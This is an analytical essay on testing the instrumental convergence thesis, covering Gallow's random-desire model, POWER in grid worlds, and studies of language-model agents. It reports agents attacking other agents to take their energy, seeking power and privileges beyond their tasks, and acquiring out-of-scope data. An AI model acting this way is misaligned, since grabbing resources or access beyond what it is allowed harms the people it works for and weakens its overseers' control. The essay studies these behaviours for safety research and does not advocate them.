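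Free energy and dollars come closest to meeting all four conditions, at least on Earth and in a working economy. It is still an open question how many agents would gain from more of either, because that depends on what they already have and what they want. Gallow asks what agents with randomly chosen desires would do, but testing energy or dollars this way would also require specifying how much of them the agents start with.

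## Testing the thesis on resources fixed in advance

If people can recognise and measure a resource, an experimenter can test whether it helps most agents and whether most agents pursue it. A fair test needs a resource named beforehand, a stated range of goals, a comparison between having the resource and lacking it, and a possible result that would count against the thesis.

Suppose an experimenter wants to test the claim that computing time is useful to an AI agent. She writes 40 tasks, from sorting files to forecasting rainfall, and gives the agent one hour of computing time for each. She then repeats each task with four hours. Before starting, she announces that the claim fails if the extra time improves the results on fewer than half of the tasks. Otherwise she could say afterwards that the extra time wasn't a resource for the tasks it didn't help with, which would make the claim true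 by definition.

She also needs to run each task many times, because results may vary by chance from one attempt to the next. If they do, about 20 of the 40 tasks will go better on the second attempt even if the extra time doesn't help.

This experiment tests the weak thesis, because the experimenter decides how much computing time the agent has. To test the strong thesis, she could give the agent one hour and let it take more by accepting a drawback, such as a ten-minute delay for each extra hour. The results of the two tests may differ. Extra time might help with 31 of the 40 tasks while the agent takes it for only 4, perhaps to avoid the delay. Or the agent might take it for all 40, including those where it doesn't help. The experimenter should also record how much extra time the agent takes, because Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe rests on a strong version of the thesis,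 and taking one extra hour is little reason to expect that an agent would seize a data centre.

Tests of pursuit also need a decoy, because an agent may take something just because it looks worth taking. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), language-model agents reliably collected a key to get through a door that blocked their way across a grid. Without the door, the key was useless, but it still influenced the agents' behaviour. The grid with the door could not, on its own, have shown how much the agents' pursuit of the key depended on needing it.

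### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow tests the strong thesis by calculating what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He calls the agent Sia. A "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number. Each act gives each world a probability, which determines the act's expected utility. Gallow imagines an observer who knows nothing about Sia's desires, and he assumes that:

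- the observer expects every world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well;
- the number for a world is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it;
- learning the number for one world reveals nothing about the others.

An act counts as convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it from *n* acts is greater than 1/*n*. This is a low bar, since an 11 per cent chance is enough in a choice among ten acts.

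Some desires, such as wanting only to deliver milk as soon as possible, make it irrational to gather resources. Gallow proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. But he agrees that this doesn't count against the thesis, which is about how likely each kind of desire is.

His calculation shows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Suppose that seizing a power station leads to one world, leaving it alone leads to another, and the average number for a world is 5. If Sia's desires give the first world 8 and the second 2, she will seize the power station. The mirror image of these desires gives the first world 2 and the second 8, so she will leave it alone. Every set of desires has an equally probable mirror image that reverses the preference, so the chance that Sia prefers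 to seize the power station is one half. The same argument works when the acts have uncertain results.

With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another leads to either of two other worlds with equal probability, and a third leads to any of four more. Averaging over several worlds pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, so the certain act is the most likely to be best, and also the most likely to be worst. If the worlds' utilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

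Sia therefore tends to leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources would generally leave less to chance. It sometimes will, since spare fuel can make a journey more predictable, but he notes that the results of new technology may be hard to foresee.

Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes her desires now. Keeping her desires lets her choose whichever of two worlds she now prefers, while changing them leads only to a third. If the observer's probabilities are the same for all three worlds, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

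Finally, Sia tends to keep later choices open. In one of Gallow's examples, she is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are ten prizes, the first has a 1/10 probability of being her favourite, so she will wait on the first day with a probability of 9/10.

This tendency may not favour resources, even though they often keep choices open. Gallow points out that it does not always favour even survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, so, other things being equal, she will probably play. By the same reasoning, she might well stake all her money on a game that continues only while she wins, instead of going home with it.

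Gallow finds no tendency to acquire resources, but he never calculates a case in which one of the acts is to collect a particular resource.

### Whether resources buy later control

In a forum discussion of Gallow's draft, a commenter objected that nothing in his models resembles the acts on Bostrom's list. Resources are useful because an agent can spend them later. The commenter suggested a model in which a thousand numbers describe the state of the world and an agent has a million steps to change them. It can make small changes directly, or first gather resources and develop technology that give it more control later. The commenter thought most random goals would then favour gathering resources early.

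Gallow replied that such a model would have two opposing tendencies. If gathering resources leads to more choices, more of the agent's possible plans will begin that way, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He did not know which tendency would be stronger. The commenter then removed both by making the environment fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same, so that technology would only increase the size of each change, from 0.01 to 0.1.

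The commenter also argued that Gallow's even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas the thesis is about how plans begin. Any two plans can be equally likely to be preferred even if nearly all of the best plans begin by improving technology. The commenter is right, and this distinction explains why Gallow's result is compatible with Tarsney's theorems, which compare sets of plans.

A smaller version of the commenter's model shows what else the answer depends on. In this version, a single number starts at 0 and the agent has four steps. The agent can raise or lower the number by 0.01 at each step, or it can use the first step to get a tool that lets it raise or lower the number by 0.1 at each of the other three. Each of the three possible first moves (up, down or getting the tool) can therefore lead to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete histories.

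If the agent's desires give each history a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the 24 histories is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent then gets the tool with probability 1/3, so it has no tendency towards the tool. But suppose the agent wants the number to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. Without the tool, the number can finish at most 0.04 from zero. With the tool, it can finish at ±0.1 or ±0.3. The tool is therefore better whenever the target is more than 0.07 from zero, which is true of about 77 per cent of targets.

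So Gallow's assumption of independence matters a lot. Under it, a resource can't help an agent by letting it go further in a direction it likes, because the next world in that direction is as likely to be terrible as wonderful. Several people in the discussion objected that agents value similar worlds similarly, which seems right for most goals anyone would give an AI. An agent that wants a room at 20 degrees will nearly always prefer 19 degrees to 5. Gallow answered a related objection by asking which distribution he should have used instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of for an agent whose desires could be anything.

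The reply about later control brings back part of the functional definition. If "resources" are whatever an agent can use to get more control, then resources increase control by definition. But it does not follow that control helps with most goals. In the small model, whether it does depends on how the agent's desires vary from one history to another. An observer can also measure the tool's effect on the number without knowing the target. To apply the argument to electricity or money, someone would have to show that they increase an agent's control in a similar way.

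Another commenter thought the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces in AI systems. If so, we cannot determine what these systems will do by studying random histories or random targets.

### POWER on a grid

Harris and his collaborators at Gladstone AI computed POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of average optimal value, in simulated grids where an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is at each step. They sampled many reward functions, each of which gave every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

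In a three-by-three grid, the agent has more POWER in the centre than in a corner. If the agent cares about little beyond its next step, its POWER is 3/4 in a corner, where it can choose the best of three cells; 4/5 in the middle of a side, where it can choose from four; and 5/6 in the centre, where it can choose from five.

In a maze, a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends, while a far-sighted agent has the most near the centre. The experimenters compared two junctions with the same number of exits. One is within 7 steps of every cell, while the other is at least 10 steps from the far corner. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the central one. The experimenters found similar patterns in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

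Harris concludes that POWER becomes concentrated in fewer places as agents become more far-sighted. The heat maps can exaggerate this. In the animation that runs through discount rates from 0.01 to 0.99, each frame's colours run from its lowest value to its highest, so even a small difference looks large. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by less than about 0.01 when the discount rate is 0.99.

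Position is the only resource in these experiments. An observer can recognise a junction on the map before calculating its POWER, so the claim that junctions are useful is not true by definition. But the agents have nothing to collect or spend, so the results are not evidence about energy or money. They are also evidence only about the weak thesis, because an agent with a particular goal will pass through the centre of the maze only if the centre is on the way to that goal.

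Harris says that later experiments with two agents on the same grid provide "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". Agents with unrelated goals tended to compete over valuable positions. For instance, one far-sighted agent benefited from being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor. But it had to stand at the entrance to do so, which limited its own movements, and it valued its own options more.

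"Experimental evidence" seems too strong a description. The computer worked out what followed from the maps and rewards the researchers had chosen, so the results are closer to the birthday theorem than to an observation of how agents behave. The method could still help test how useful a named resource is. A researcher could limit how far the agents can travel, put a battery in one cell, and count how many random reward functions give a better result when the battery is there.

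### Language models competing for energy

Experiments with language models don't require choosing a distribution over random goals, because the models already have tendencies from their training. But few of these experiments measure resources. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that researchers often measure power-seeking as a tendency to evade human control or to defeat people by illegitimate means. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked "instrumental" answers through a model's training as they rose from 25 to 46 per cent and then fell to 12. None of its six categories of question was about acquiring resources. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) came closer to measuring resources, using annotations to score economic, physical and social power separately in text-based games.

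In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) fixed the resource, energy, in advance. They placed agents based on eight language models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 cells with scattered sources of energy. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and it dies if it runs out. The prompts described the world and the available actions but gave the agents no goal.

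The best agent tested alone, based on GPT-4.1, reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. Because the agents had no task that determined how much energy was enough, we can't say whether this was more than they needed, though it looks that way. In a larger group, once energy was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled near the energy sources, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring.

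In another experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Either could kill the other and take its energy, or share some of its own. As a control, Masumori and Ikegami repeated the experiment with a prompt that described the situation as a game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, game prompt | Shared, default prompt | Shared, game prompt |
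|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This tests whether the models pursue energy, and the results are mixed. Five of the eight models never attacked under either prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. Calling the situation a game reduced GPT-4o's attacks from 83 to 17 per cent, although energy was just as useful as before. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests there may have been only six trials per model and prompt. Some of the differences could therefore easily be due to chance.

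Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. If so, an agent might attack because characters in stories about starvation do, rather than because it has worked out that energy would serve some further goal. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the agents a range of tasks, including some they could finish with the energy they already had, and seeing whether they still attacked during those tasks.

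### Language models at work

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, did give their agents tasks. They put seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Depending on the condition, the instructions included both, one or neither of two statements: that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, and that someone would review its work for shortcuts.

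Azarm and colleagues count acquiring resources as power-seeking only if it goes beyond what the task requires. A language model judge scored resource acquisition separately from self-preservation, increasing autonomy, changing the environment and concealment. The average score for resource acquisition was 0.87 per cent, with GPT-5-mini highest at 3.7 per cent. The judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The threat of termination did not increase the overall rate, which was 2 per cent when the instructions contained neither the threat nor the other statement tested, and 1 per cent when they contained only the threat.

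As a positive control, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged every run, but the average score for resource acquisition was only 7.4 per cent. That makes 7.4 per cent a better reference point than 100 for the 0.87 per cent. On this scale, GPT-5-mini with no encouragement scored half as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when told to seek power.

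The low scores count somewhat against the strong thesis for these models in this kind of work. But the scores could be low because extra resources were of little use. Azarm and colleagues designed the tasks so that seeking power would be an advantage, but did not measure whether models succeeded more often with more memory or wider access. The models were also supposed to work with the least access necessary, so they may have refused anything extra because they were following instructions.

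Models showed power-seeking more often when they took 16 to 20 turns on a task (8.7 per cent) than when they finished in 5 or fewer (1.0 per cent). This could mean that models seek more power on harder tasks, but longer attempts also contain more actions for the judge to flag.

The figures are much higher in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), which measures how often agents acquire data outside the scope of their task. All ten agents did so, at rates from 6.77 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the difference from *SysAdmin* may come from the fact that *PrivacyPeek* counts any out-of-scope data that appears in what an agent observes during a task. An agent that opens a whole file to read one line could therefore count as acquiring the rest. It has more information than it needs, but it may not have been trying to get it.

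Agents that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more out-of-scope data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This would support the weak thesis if the extra data helped them complete the tasks, since information is supposed to help with many goals. But the correlation could have other causes. An agent that refuses a task neither completes it nor acquires much data, and more capable agents may open more files. When refusals are excluded by counting only completed tasks, every agent's rate of acquisition rises, but this still doesn't show that the extra data helped. A researcher could test that by blocking access to the out-of-scope data and seeing whether the agents completed fewer tasks.
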